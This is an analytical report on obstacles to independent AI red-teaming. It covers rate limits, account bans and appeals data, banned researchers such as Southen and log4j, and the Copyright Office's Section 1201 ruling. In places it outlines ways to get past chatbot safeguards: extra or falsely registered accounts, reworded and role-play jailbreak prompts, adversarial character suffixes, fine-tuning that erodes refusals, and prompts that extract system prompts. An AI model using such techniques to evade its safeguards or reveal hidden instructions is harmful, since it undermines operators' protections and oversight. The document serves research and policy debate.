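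Independent trials are hard to get. A tester might reach 30,000 trials by sending 300 prompts 100 times each. If failures depend mostly on the wording, the repeats add little, and the evidence about prompts in general is closer to that from 300 trials, which puts the limit nearer 1 in 100. The company may also change the product during a long test. If it replaces the model on day 15 of 30, each version gets about 15,000 trials, and the limit for each is 1 in 5,000.

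Comparing how a chatbot treats different users can also take many prompts. A tester needs about 3,800 prompts per persona to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that a chatbot refuses one persona 3 percent of the time and another 2 percent. Detecting a difference as large as the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, roughly 11 percent against 3.6 percent, takes only about 190 prompts per persona, which one person can type in a day or two. Rate limits are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for research on rare failures and small differences.

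### Waiting, paying and spreading

A tester who reaches a rate limit can comply with it by waiting. Wang and colleagues kept to at most 1,200 queries a day on chat pages, and at that pace 30,000 trials take 25 days. The product may change during that time.

However, waiting doesn't help with the ban on scripts. Entering 30,000 prompts by hand, at one a minute, takes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time typing. On a chat page, the ban can therefore be a bigger obstacle than the rate limit. A company may also have good reason to care more about the ban, since people need scripts to copy a model or flood a service.

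Paying for a higher limit is not a bypass either, because the company is selling the extra requests. But subscribers may get a different model or extra features, so results from the most expensive plan may not apply to the free one, which most of the public may be using.

A tester can also spread the requests over ten accounts and finish a 30-day test in three days. If the purpose is to exceed the limit on one account, this seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule against circumventing rate limits. It also looks much like an attempt to copy the model, so the company may close all ten accounts. It is less clear whether the rule covers ten colleagues who each use their own account normally, because each stays within the limit but together they send as many requests as one person with ten accounts.

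The reason for using extra accounts matters more than their number. A researcher comparing personas needs separate accounts because a shared account history would spoil the result. Asking the same questions from every account only saves time, and the researcher could often have waited, paid or used the API instead. Researchers who say they needed many accounts should explain which of these reasons applied.

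### When a tester can stay within the rules

The API solves most of the problems of running tests in large numbers. Anthropic's ban on bots exempts people with an API key, and developers can buy much higher rate limits than a chat page offers. Each request can also start without any memory of earlier ones, so a tester doesn't need a fresh account for every conversation. But the API lacks the account history and age settings that a persona test may be meant to study, and its answers can differ from those on the chat page. It is a particularly poor substitute for the chat page in research on children. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) restrict the API to adults and forbid its use in services that people under 18 are likely to use.

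Testers can avoid breaking a company's rules by getting its permission. Anthropic's policy forbids intentional bypassing only "without prior authorization", and Google allows adversarial prompts in its own safety and bug testing programs. Anthropic also invites some users to apply for adjusted safeguards, but the two programs its policy names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, not bias or child protection. But testers with permission may not see what the public sees. If the company loosens the filters for an account, tests on that account can't measure how often the filters stop ordinary users. The company also knows which accounts belong to testers, so anyone using the results has to trust that it treats those accounts like any others.

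An open-weight model also can't change during a long test, and testers can supply a persona as text instead of registering under a false name. Open-weight models are the best choice for many questions about how language models treat different kinds of people, but not for questions about a company's age checks or account memory.

Few of these routes are open to a tester who wants to know how a closed chatbot responds to a user registered as 14. An adult account may get a different version, the API has no teenage accounts, and an open-weight model is a different product. The tester can ask the company for a test account, recruit real teenagers and expose them to whatever the chatbot writes, or enter a false birth date. For questions about self-harm or sexual content, only the false birth date lets the tester proceed without the company's consent or a child's involvement.

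## How account bans work and whom they have hit

A tester who registers with a false birth date, runs a script or keeps rewording blocked prompts may lose the account. This stops the whole test and any other work that depends on the account, whereas a filter stops only one message. AI companies publish general grounds for bans, and Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. Those figures don't show how many of the banned users were researchers, so evidence about banned researchers comes mostly from the researchers themselves.

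### From flag to ban

Enforcement usually begins with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar mix of automatic detection and user reports.

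Once the software has flagged something, OpenAI promises only that its team "may review flagged content". In its European report for 2024, OpenAI said that trained staff typically confirmed the individual violations that could lead to a user losing the account, while an automated system kept each account's record and sent the warnings. The 2026 page doesn't repeat this, so a tester can't count on anyone reading the prompts before a penalty.

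OpenAI weighs the severity of a violation and the user's past violations when it chooses a penalty. This makes sense for ordinary users, whose repeat violations are rarely accidental. But a tester who sends 500 variations of a forbidden request can quickly build up a worse record than most abusers.

The mildest penalty is a warning, which leaves the account open. On its help page, OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters and "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns" among the reasons for a warning. For some violations, it gives the user a deadline to correct the problem, which a red teamer can often do only by ending the test. OpenAI may also suspend an account temporarily, or close it permanently if violations continue. In the worst cases, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, it can close the account after a single violation.

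Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. The company warns API customers when the running total of violations across their whole account reaches certain thresholds. If two doctoral students share their laboratory's account, their flagged prompts count together. One student's study of hate speech could bring the account close to a warning before the other sends any prompts about self-harm.

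### How far a ban reaches

Anthropic can put an entire organization on hold because of unusual activity. This locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing, although any of them can ask for a review. OpenAI also shuts off organizations, the shared accounts through which teams use its API. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI shut off their organization on March 30 without naming a violation and rejected an appeal within a day. *Account Deactivated* (2026), by another user, describes an email that ended an organization's access immediately. Both reports come only from the users themselves, and the developer in Kazakhstan was building software, not testing AI.

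Companies also try to keep banned users from coming back. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia and blocked it from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has blocked credit cards and email addresses. Blocking a university department's card may affect colleagues who had nothing to do with the test.

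The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports that repeated violations in Gemini can sometimes affect the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and documents.

Access bought through another firm's product can also be cut off. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a memo in which a co-founder of xAI told staff that Anthropic's models had stopped responding in the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing models. xAI is a competitor and not an independent tester, but many university laboratories both audit models and train their own, so the same terms could also affect them.

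### Appeals

OpenAI emails appeal links with its notices and has a form for people who can't open the email. On the form, OpenAI asks for account details and why the user thinks the decision was a mistake. Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form, and currently warns of slow replies after a recent launch.

These forms suit someone whose account the company has flagged in error. They suit a red teamer less well, because the software correctly flagged forbidden prompts that the tester sent on purpose. The tester needs the company to make an exception for research rather than correct a mistake. OpenAI's general instructions for appeals don't explain how it would judge that request.

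In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared what seven companies disclosed about enforcement. They checked whether each company publicly described how it finds and punishes violations, gave users reasons for its decisions, and offered a way to appeal.

| Company | Process disclosed | Reasons given | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
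| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are out of date. Anthropic now takes appeals and publishes how many it receives. Gemini users can appeal by following the instructions in the notice, according to Kiến Thức, and some of Google's developer tools have a separate form. Paying users of one such tool, Antigravity, complained in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* that Google was slow to answer their appeals and rejected them automatically.

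OpenAI's published policy has changed too. On its help page, OpenAI says that a closure notice contains the reason, but on its moderation page it says only that it "may notify" users with details. Anthropic still discloses its methods and lists general grounds for bans, but on its help page it doesn't promise to tell banned users which prompt or rule was responsible. The entries for Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere are best read as a record of early 2024.

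OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says European users can challenge certain moderation decisions through the company's complaint system, and it refers to out-of-court dispute settlement under the Act. This gives a banned researcher in Berlin a possible route that a colleague in Chicago lacks, but the account stays closed while the complaint is pending unless OpenAI agrees to restore it.

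### What the totals show

Anthropic has published half-yearly figures in its transparency reports of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
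| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. More users, a crackdown on accounts opened in bulk and stricter filters would each increase the number of bans. The higher rate of successful appeals could come from more mistaken bans or from more lenient reviewers.

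The 10.6 percent figure covers only bans that were appealed, about 3.5 percent of the total. If the rest were wrong just as often, Anthropic would have banned some 1.2 million accounts by mistake in six months. The real number is probably much lower, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of disposable accounts. But it is probably higher than 42,000, because some honest customers give up without appealing.

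The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems, nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate. But the European figure includes decisions about single posts as well as accounts, and a platform risks much less by restoring a post than by readmitting a user it suspects of fraud.

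OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable worldwide total. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for data and 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but not bans or appeals. Its European data include warnings under "suspension", so the suspension total includes people who never lost access.

OpenAI admitted to incorrectly suspending a number of users on June 5, 2026 and restored their accounts within three hours, according to a copy of its status record in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). The fix didn't help every banned user. According to a reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user's ban came a day before the mass error, and specialists had reviewed it by hand. The reply dates the error to July 5, apparently a slip for June 5.

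### Researchers who lost accounts

The best-known case is that of Reid Southen, an artist who investigated Midjourney with the scientist Gary Marcus and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation, and didn't refund his subscriptions, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten users with suspension or legal action, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a way to deter such research.

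Southen co-wrote the paper, so this account comes from one side of the dispute, though it is more specific than most. It also shows the limits of a yes-or-no comparison, since Midjourney is one of the three companies for which the paper found evidence of an appeals process.

Image generators are awkward to test for copying because the tester has to ask for something close to the original, such as a film still, and a user who wants a free copy would ask for the same thing. The company can't tell the two apart from the prompt alone. After several suspensions, though, Midjourney also had the published findings to help it tell them apart.

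Longpre and colleagues also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had suspended accounts during public-interest research, although Midjourney imposed the most suspensions. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check what the researchers sent or whether the company had a good reason to act. The reports also can't show how common suspensions are, because they came from informal talks among colleagues who had chosen to do this kind of work.

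But the same paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax" and reports that many researchers studied its models despite their worries. In early 2024, then, a ban was a real risk for someone testing ChatGPT but not the usual outcome. Companies have since built much more elaborate systems for detecting misuse, and Anthropic alone now bans about ten times as many accounts in half a year, but this doesn't show whether the risk for researchers has grown in proportion.

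A suspension early in a test can also force a researcher to leave a product out of a study. The study then covers only products whose makers tolerated the test, and readers don't learn whether the missing one was safer. Its maker's strictness about accounts is no evidence either way about how the product would have answered.

### The log4j case

In October 2026, a security researcher who goes by log4j reported losing an OpenAI account. log4j had been taking apart a television, not testing ChatGPT, but the case is relevant to AI testing because anyone who measures how a model handles security work has to send it similar material.

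The Vietnamese news site CafeF gives the fullest report of a ban in *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì làm việc này* (2026). The security expert log4j opened up a 2025 Samsung TV, connected to its circuit board and gained full control of its software. log4j then listed what was inside in a series of posts, including services that listened for speech and recognized what was on the screen. About two days later, on October 23, OpenAI deactivated log4j's account. Its email cited "Cyber Abuse" and offered an appeal, but didn't identify any prompt or activity.

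Much of this comes only from log4j, including the reported loss of about $500 and some saved-up usage allowances. log4j also says they had never used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit flaws, only to reverse engineer software on a local machine. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program works without its original code. Security researchers use it to find faults, but criminals also use it to break in.

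It isn't clear whether the television had anything to do with the ban. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports log4j's claim that the ban followed the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, on Samsung televisions. But CafeF notes that the post announcing the ban didn't mention the television, and that log4j elsewhere mentioned only working on many different program files. Kiến Thức reported that, as of October 28, OpenAI hadn't confirmed what triggered the flag.

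Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that users shouldn't lose accounts simply for reverse engineering devices. Gogineni called the blocks largely accidental and said a fix was under way. This supports log4j's complaint that the system catches legitimate work, but it doesn't establish that log4j's own ban was a mistake, because Gogineni was describing the restrictions as a whole.

Other users told CafeF's sources similar stories about the same "Cyber Abuse" label. One said OpenAI had rejected an appeal in under an hour with a form letter, while another said repeated appeals had restored an account in about 20 minutes. Nobody has verified either story. If both are true, a tester's first rejection may not be final.

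log4j called the classifier very primitive and turned to running AI models on machines at home, having already started to buy the hardware. By log4j's own estimate, this makes sense only for someone who can spare $50,000 to $100,000. It can work for a researcher who uses AI to study televisions, but not for one whose subject is ChatGPT itself.

Users can lose access even after a company has approved them. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user whom OpenAI had cleared for security work reported losing that access in August without notice. The user said OpenAI's support staff blamed a technical fault and advised reapplying, but the new check found them ineligible. Two others in the thread reported losing the same access at about the same time. Their ordinary accounts stayed open, but any study that relied on the special access would have stopped.

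### Finishing a study before the ban

Even a small risk of a ban per prompt adds up over a long test. Suppose a study consists of 500 prompts that the company's software will flag, and each flag carries a 0.2 percent chance of a ban. The chance of finishing the study on one account is 0.998^500, or about 37 percent. On average, the tester would send about 316 of the prompts.

The 0.2 percent is an assumption, as no company publishes such a figure. For the study to have a 95 percent chance of finishing, the risk would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, or one ban per 10,000 flagged prompts. At 0.2 percent, a study with 2,000 flagged prompts would finish less than 2 percent of the time.

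In practice, the risk of a ban rises as violations accumulate, because OpenAI takes past violations into account and Anthropic uses thresholds. The first hundred prompts may be fairly safe and the next hundred much riskier. Under a strict threshold of, say, 200 violations, no single account could complete the study.

Bans, like filters, tend to remove the prompts most likely to draw out harmful answers. Losing those prompts matters more than losing a random sample of the test.

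Suppose 400 of the 500 prompts are mild and carry no risk of a ban, while the other 100 are severe and carry a 1 percent risk each. The average risk per prompt is still 0.2 percent, and the chance of finishing is still about 37 percent. Suppose also that the chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 percent of the mild prompts and 10 percent of the severe ones. A complete study would find about 14 harmful answers in 500, or 2.8 percent.

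Testers often start with mild prompts and work up to severe ones. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, the last 100 of them severe, and the ban comes after 20 of the severe ones. The tester has sent 420 prompts and can expect about 6 harmful answers, or 1.4 percent. That is about half the rate the full test would be expected to show, because the 80 unsent prompts are all severe.

Shuffling the prompts beforehand removes most of this error, because a ban then cuts off mild and severe prompts in roughly equal proportions. Shuffling can't recover the answer to a prompt that triggered the ban. A tester who gets a warning halfway through will still be tempted to drop the harshest remaining prompts, which would bias the results even if the account survives.

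Bans also distort comparisons between companies. If one company closes the account after 150 prompts and another allows all 500, the two harm rates are based on different sets of prompts. A fair comparison uses only the prompts that both products received, but this may leave out the material the study was about. A tester should at least report how many prompts each account sent, in what order, and what the company said when it closed the account.

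A banned tester can open a new account to finish testing, but Kiến Thức warns that this may break the rules and count against the user in an appeal. It can also change the measurement, because the new account has no history.

### What else goes with the account

Losing access to an account often does more harm than losing the money spent on it. Southen and log4j each put their financial losses in the hundreds of dollars, which hurts an individual but not a funded laboratory. Longpre and colleagues stress that researchers need the same accounts for their other work. A group might use one API account to test a chatbot for bias, sort interview transcripts and run a student's thesis experiments, and a ban prompted by the bias test would stop all three.

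Banned testers may also lose their records. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can retrieve depending on the violation. This could seriously affect red teamers, because the conversations that broke the policy are the evidence for their findings. Testers who save each exchange as they go avoid this problem and have a record to show if the company disputes the results.

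A banned tester also can't run the test again, whether to add a control condition requested by a paper's reviewers or to check a company's claim that it has fixed the fault. A colleague who repeats the prompts from another account risks a ban too.

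## Whether US copyright law forbids bypassing AI restrictions

A tester who opens a new account after a ban, or rewords a blocked prompt, may break the company's rules. Some researchers feared they were also breaking federal copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, which probably include at least some of the software behind a chatbot. In 2023 and 2024, researchers and industry groups asked the US government for an exemption. The government refused, mainly because it concluded that the law probably didn't apply to their research.

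### What counts as a lock

Congress passed the law in 1998, when it worried that people could make near-perfect digital copies of films and music and distribute them on a vast scale. The typical offender is someone who breaks the encryption on a DVD. That person can violate the law even if everything they do with the film afterwards is legal.

The Act's ban on circumvention applies only to a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". To circumvent is to descramble or decrypt a work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair a technological measure", without the copyright owner's authority. That definition understandably worried people whose work involves bypassing chatbot filters. But a measure effectively controls access only if, in its ordinary operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, before anyone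 can reach the work. A password is the simplest example, because the user has to type in something that the owner has issued or accepted.

A tester therefore violates Section 1201 only if a copyrighted work is behind the restriction, the restriction effectively controls access to that work, and the tester bypasses the restriction itself.

### How exemptions work

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the Act, including ones for libraries, reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. It also set up a review every three years, in which the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy. The first review, in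 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

Supporters of an exemption have to show four things, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The exemption must concern works that copyright protects. The planned use must be at least probably legal under copyright law. The ban on circumvention must be what hinders that use. The harm from the ban must exist already or be likely within the next three years. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", and in practice supporters must provide the evidence. They don't get the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether a use is legal.

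Even a successful petition gives limited protection. An exemption doesn't release anyone from a contract or from other laws, and it doesn't lift the Act's separate ban on supplying tools made for circumvention. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) warns that most people who qualify for an exemption need someone else's help to use it, so the ban on supplying tools can make the exemption worthless. A laboratory with an exemption could bypass access controls for its own research, but the exemption wouldn't protect it if it gave other laboratories the software to do the same.

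Security researchers already had an exemption for good-faith security research on computer programs, provided they had lawfully acquired the device or had permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, feared that this exemption left out much AI testing. For example, getting a chatbot to discriminate by race may not count as finding a security flaw. Testers can also have trouble meeting the exemption's conditions, because subscribing to ChatGPT doesn't mean acquiring OpenAI's servers, and someone OpenAI has banned can hardly claim its permission.

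### From bias to trustworthiness

Jonathan Weiss's petition on bias research covered only generative AI models, which produce text or images, and included safeguards against misuse. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) quotes Weiss's warning that biases in these models could worsen existing problems of race, gender and ethnicity. Weiss proposed no wording for the rule, filed no opening comment and didn't attend the hearing, so others made most of the case for the exemption.

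The Hacking Policy Council and a policy company called OpenPolicy asked for a much broader exemption. It would cover computer programs on any device "on which an AI system operates", and research on copied material, sexual imagery and other harmful output as well as bias. Weiss, HackerOne and a group of academics, including several who had written the safe harbor paper with Longpre, supported this version. At the hearing in April 2024, Longpre called the line between generative and other AI "a little bit artificial", since both can harm people and need testing.

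The petition also had support inside government. Two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's computer crime and intellectual property section wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. Shira Perlmutter, the Register at the time, agreed that the research was valuable, but an exemption also required supporters to show that Section 1201 was hindering that research.

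### Who objected, and why

The objections came from ACT (a trade association for app makers), the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. No chatbot developer filed an opposition in its own name.

Critics worried that the proposed exemption was too broad. Manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any device with an AI system on it might let people break the copy protection on films. A lawyer for Joint Creators II said the wording could cover "any computer under the sun". This was a fair criticism of the draft, but it had little to do with questioning a chatbot about race or medicine.

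The opponents' other main objection, which was more damaging, was that the supporters hadn't identified any access control they needed to bypass. Nobody was proposing to crack passwords, and filters and rate limits didn't seem to control access to any copyrighted work. The researchers' obstacle was the terms of service, and the Copyright Office has no power to release anyone from a contract. The opponents also thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology, when Congress and several agencies were already working on them.

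To get an exemption, researchers had to argue that their own methods might be illegal, while groups that normally want Section 1201 read broadly argued that it didn't apply. NTIA had complained about a similar problem before. Neither side in these proceedings has much reason to ask whether the law covers the conduct at all, so the agency wanted the Copyright Office to take up the question itself.

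### What the supporters did prove

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to programs that form part of generative AI systems and that companies run on their own servers, because every example of obstructed research involved such programs. Nobody had shown that Section 1201 hindered research on open-weight models. According to the supporters' main study, independent researchers concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because this carried no risk of a ban.

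She also dropped a condition in the supporters' draft that would have limited the exemption to research done with permission from the system's owner or operator. The supporters' complaint was that companies withheld permission, and a researcher who has permission doesn't need an exemption.

The supporters did fairly well on two of the four requirements. Perlmutter thought copyright probably protected at least some of the programs involved, such as the interface and the software that filters prompts or counts requests. She was less sure about the models, because it was unsettled whether copyright protects them, and a chatbot's users may never have access to the model if another program carries messages between them and it.

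She also found that the research was probably legal under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes and the effect on its market. Perlmutter found that all four factors would favor the researchers, if they were copying anything protected at all. The researchers publish findings about a program rather than a substitute for it, and a company that fixes the faults they find improves its product.

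The petition failed on the other two requirements. To explain why, Perlmutter went through the restrictions one at a time.

### Opening another account

A login system is an access control under Section 1201 because it requires a password or other credential. The academics told the Copyright Office that a banned researcher might regain access with a new phone number and credit card, or through a colleague's account.

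According to the U.S. Copyright Office, most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even when the user has no right to them. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a 2004 New York case, the defendant had entered a valid password that the plaintiff itself had generated. The court held that this didn't bypass the password system in its "gatekeeping capacity". Another New York court held in 2012 that gaining access by deception wasn't the kind of circumvention Congress meant to stop. In 2023 a California court said that circumvention requires some manipulation of the lock, and that giving someone else a username and password isn't enough.

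Perlmutter applied the same reasoning to AI researchers. When a banned tester registers again, the company's system issues a new password and then accepts it. The tester may have deceived the company about who they are, but the login system has worked as designed. This should also be true when an adult registers as a 13-year-old to test a chatbot's protections for children, although nobody asked Perlmutter about that example.

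This is the best-supported part of the ruling, because it rests on a line of cases going back 20 years. But not all district courts take this view, and one district court doesn't have to follow another.

### Going over a rate limit

Perlmutter reasoned that a rate limit isn't a lock because it requires the user to stop doing something for a while, whereas a lock requires the user to supply something, such as a password.

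She then considered backoff, one way researchers deal with rate limits. When a request fails, the tester's software waits before trying again and doubles the wait each time, perhaps from one second to two, then four. Ten failures would add up to about 17 minutes of waiting. Perlmutter noted that OpenAI itself teaches developers to do this in its documentation and supplies the code. She saw backoff as complying with the limit rather than defeating it, which seems plainly right. Because backoff stays within the limit, it doesn't help a tester who needs more requests than the company allows.

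The other method, changing the internet address from which requests arrive, is more like evasion. The supporters had said very little about it, and Perlmutter relied mainly on one Indiana case, *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016). In that case, a website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud companies and internet providers, including traffic from legitimate users. The court held that the block didn't effectively control access, because people could still reach the site through other providers. That reasoning fits a public website better than a chatbot with a login. But a tester who changes address still needs a valid account to use the chatbot, and the cases on credentials would then apply.

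NTIA also thought that rate limits fell outside the law, but for a different reason. A rate limit takes effect only after the user has lawful access to the software, and it controls only how much they can use it.

### Rewording a blocked prompt

Perlmutter found that filters, hidden instructions and refusal training don't effectively control access to a work. A user doesn't need a code or a key to get an answer, and "a near infinite variety of prompts" will pass through.

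She added that nobody can say exactly which prompts a filter will block. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even though the researchers did not try to fool them. In a test on 200 requests, Nvidia's moderation software blocked 97 to 99 percent of the harmful ones, but also 2 to 5 percent of the helpful ones.

These error rates are a weaker argument than the missing key. Congress defined a lock by what it requires in ordinary operation, not by how often it fails, so a filter that made no mistakes would raise the same legal question. A ruling based on error rates would also become less reliable every time a company improved its filters.

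Perlmutter had a second argument, in case a court did treat a filter as a lock. Researchers get past filters with jailbreak prompts, such as a forbidden question inside a role-play. The term comes from phones, where jailbreaking means getting into the operating system to install software the maker doesn't allow. A jailbreak prompt, by contrast, goes through the same filter and model as any other prompt and leaves both working normally.

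The Act also mentions "avoid", which a company could apply to a prompt written to slip past a filter. Perlmutter replied that such a prompt may avoid the *intent* of the filter without avoiding the filter as a piece of technology. That is consistent with the cases on accounts, in which a person who deceived a login system hadn't circumvented it. Treating a reworded prompt as circumvention would also have strange results, since a nurse who rephrased a question about overdoses after an error message might then be violating federal law.

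The hardest example for her was when researchers add seemingly random characters to a prompt, which can make a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. She called this the closest thing in the evidence to traditional circumvention, but thought it might not impair the model's training any more than a cleverly worded sentence does, or a harmless prompt that happens to draw out a forbidden answer.

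The academics also mentioned fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own examples. This can weaken the earlier training that taught the model to refuse, and one study found that customers can do this by accident, even with harmless examples. Perlmutter doubted that anyone could call the earlier training a lock if customers can break it without trying. Her discussion of fine-tuning is brief, however, and her second line of reasoning is harder to apply to it, because fine-tuning changes the model and so is closer to "impairing" a measure than prompting is.

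### What an exemption would have changed

If the Copyright Office had granted the exemption, a company could no longer have used Section 1201 against a researcher who tested its chatbot in good faith. But it could still have closed the researcher's account, and kept limiting requests, changing the model without notice and hiding the word probabilities. Perlmutter concluded that companies' control over their own systems was the obstacle to the research, with or without Section 1201.

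She based this conclusion partly on the supporters' own evidence. Longpre and colleagues had written that a promise not to sue researchers doesn't stop a company from suspending them. One study included only a small test of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. The study didn't mention fear of Section 1201. Midjourney had banned Reid Southen several times, but there was no sign that it had threatened a Section 1201 claim over the new accounts. Other studies in the evidence had tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without any reported trouble.

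This argument is convincing about bans and rate limits, which an exemption can't prevent, but less convincing about the fear of being sued. A researcher may be willing to lose an account but not to face a federal lawsuit, and removing the threat of a lawsuit would help that person even if a ban were still possible. NTIA argued along these lines, noting that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201, so the agreement doesn't make the law irrelevant. It also gave weight to academics who said the law had a chilling effect on their work.

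Perlmutter replied that these statements were vague and that nobody had named a project that Section 1201 had stopped. Because she doubted that a Section 1201 claim could succeed, she wanted some objective reason to fear one, though she didn't insist on a lawsuit or a threatening letter as proof.

She also worried that an exemption for researchers might imply that everyone else who did the same things was breaking the law, when they probably weren't.

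### The dispute over hidden instructions

NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits, but disagreed about using jailbreak prompts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions the company has written for it. In NTIA's view, if a company has trained a model not to reveal these instructions in its ordinary operation, a prompt that extracts them circumvents a technological measure.

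The question matters to auditors who want to rebuild a chatbot from its hidden instructions, an approach Harvey and colleagues discussed, because someone has to extract those instructions first.

NTIA's example of a system prompt is a good one because it avoids several weaknesses in the general case. When a filter blocks an answer about painkillers, it is hard to say which copyrighted work it keeps from the user. A system prompt is a written text, and copyright may well protect one that runs to several pages, though probably not a single line telling the model to be helpful and harmless. The argument about the near infinite variety of prompts is also much weaker here, because few prompts will get a chatbot to recite its instructions, even though plenty will get it to answer.

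Perlmutter replied briefly that, for the general reasons she had already given, jailbreak prompts as the evidence described them were unlikely to involve circumvention. Two parts of that reasoning still apply when a prompt asks for a chatbot's hidden instructions. First, the prompt goes through the system like any other. Second, Congress defined a lock as something that a person can open with the owner's authority, by supplying information or going through some process. A chatbot trained to keep its instructions secret tends not to reveal them, but it has no password that would make it reveal them to an authorized user.

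NTIA could answer that the company's staff can read the instructions by logging in to internal systems, but the jailbreak prompt doesn't bypass that login. Perlmutter's position seems to fit the wording of the Act better, though a court could reasonably disagree. An auditor who plans to extract and publish a long system prompt takes a greater legal risk than one who only rewords questions.

If Perlmutter wouldn't recommend a new exemption, NTIA wanted her to interpret the existing one for security research as covering at least some AI testing. It suggested that a biased or infringing answer might itself count as a "security flaw or vulnerability." She declined because nobody had asked to expand that exemption at the proper stage, and she doubted that the evidence would have supported expanding it. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, which would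 have excluded most of the researchers.

### Why the denial was partly a win

The final rule in October 2024 followed Perlmutter's recommendation and gave the researchers no exemption, but her reasons gave them much of what they had wanted. NTIA had asked the Copyright Office to say so explicitly if it found that the claimed barriers were outside Section 1201, because the uncertainty itself burdened research. Perlmutter did that for new accounts, rate limits, adversarial prompts and fine-tuning. Researchers can now show a worried university lawyer more than 30 pages of analysis from the Copyright Office.

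Perlmutter's reasoning is in some ways better for testers than an exemption, which would have expired after three years unless renewed and would have protected only people who met its conditions. The reasoning has no expiry date, and testers don't have to prove good faith to benefit from it. It also applies to spammers and people looking for weapons recipes, because whether a prompt counts as circumvention doesn't depend on who uses it, so companies have to stop those people by other means.

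In other ways it is worse. An exemption is a regulation, whereas the recommendation is an opinion that a court may find persuasive but doesn't have to adopt. The latest case Perlmutter relied on for accounts and rate limits is from 2023, and none of the cases concerned a chatbot. Anyone relying on her analysis today would need to check later rulings, particularly on whether websites' blocks against automated visitors count as access controls.

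Perlmutter found that Section 1201 does not cover the use of new accounts, but wrote that this was "not an approval of this conduct". In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, likewise says the decision takes no position on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". A tester who opens a forbidden account may still be liable for breach of contract or under computer-crime law.

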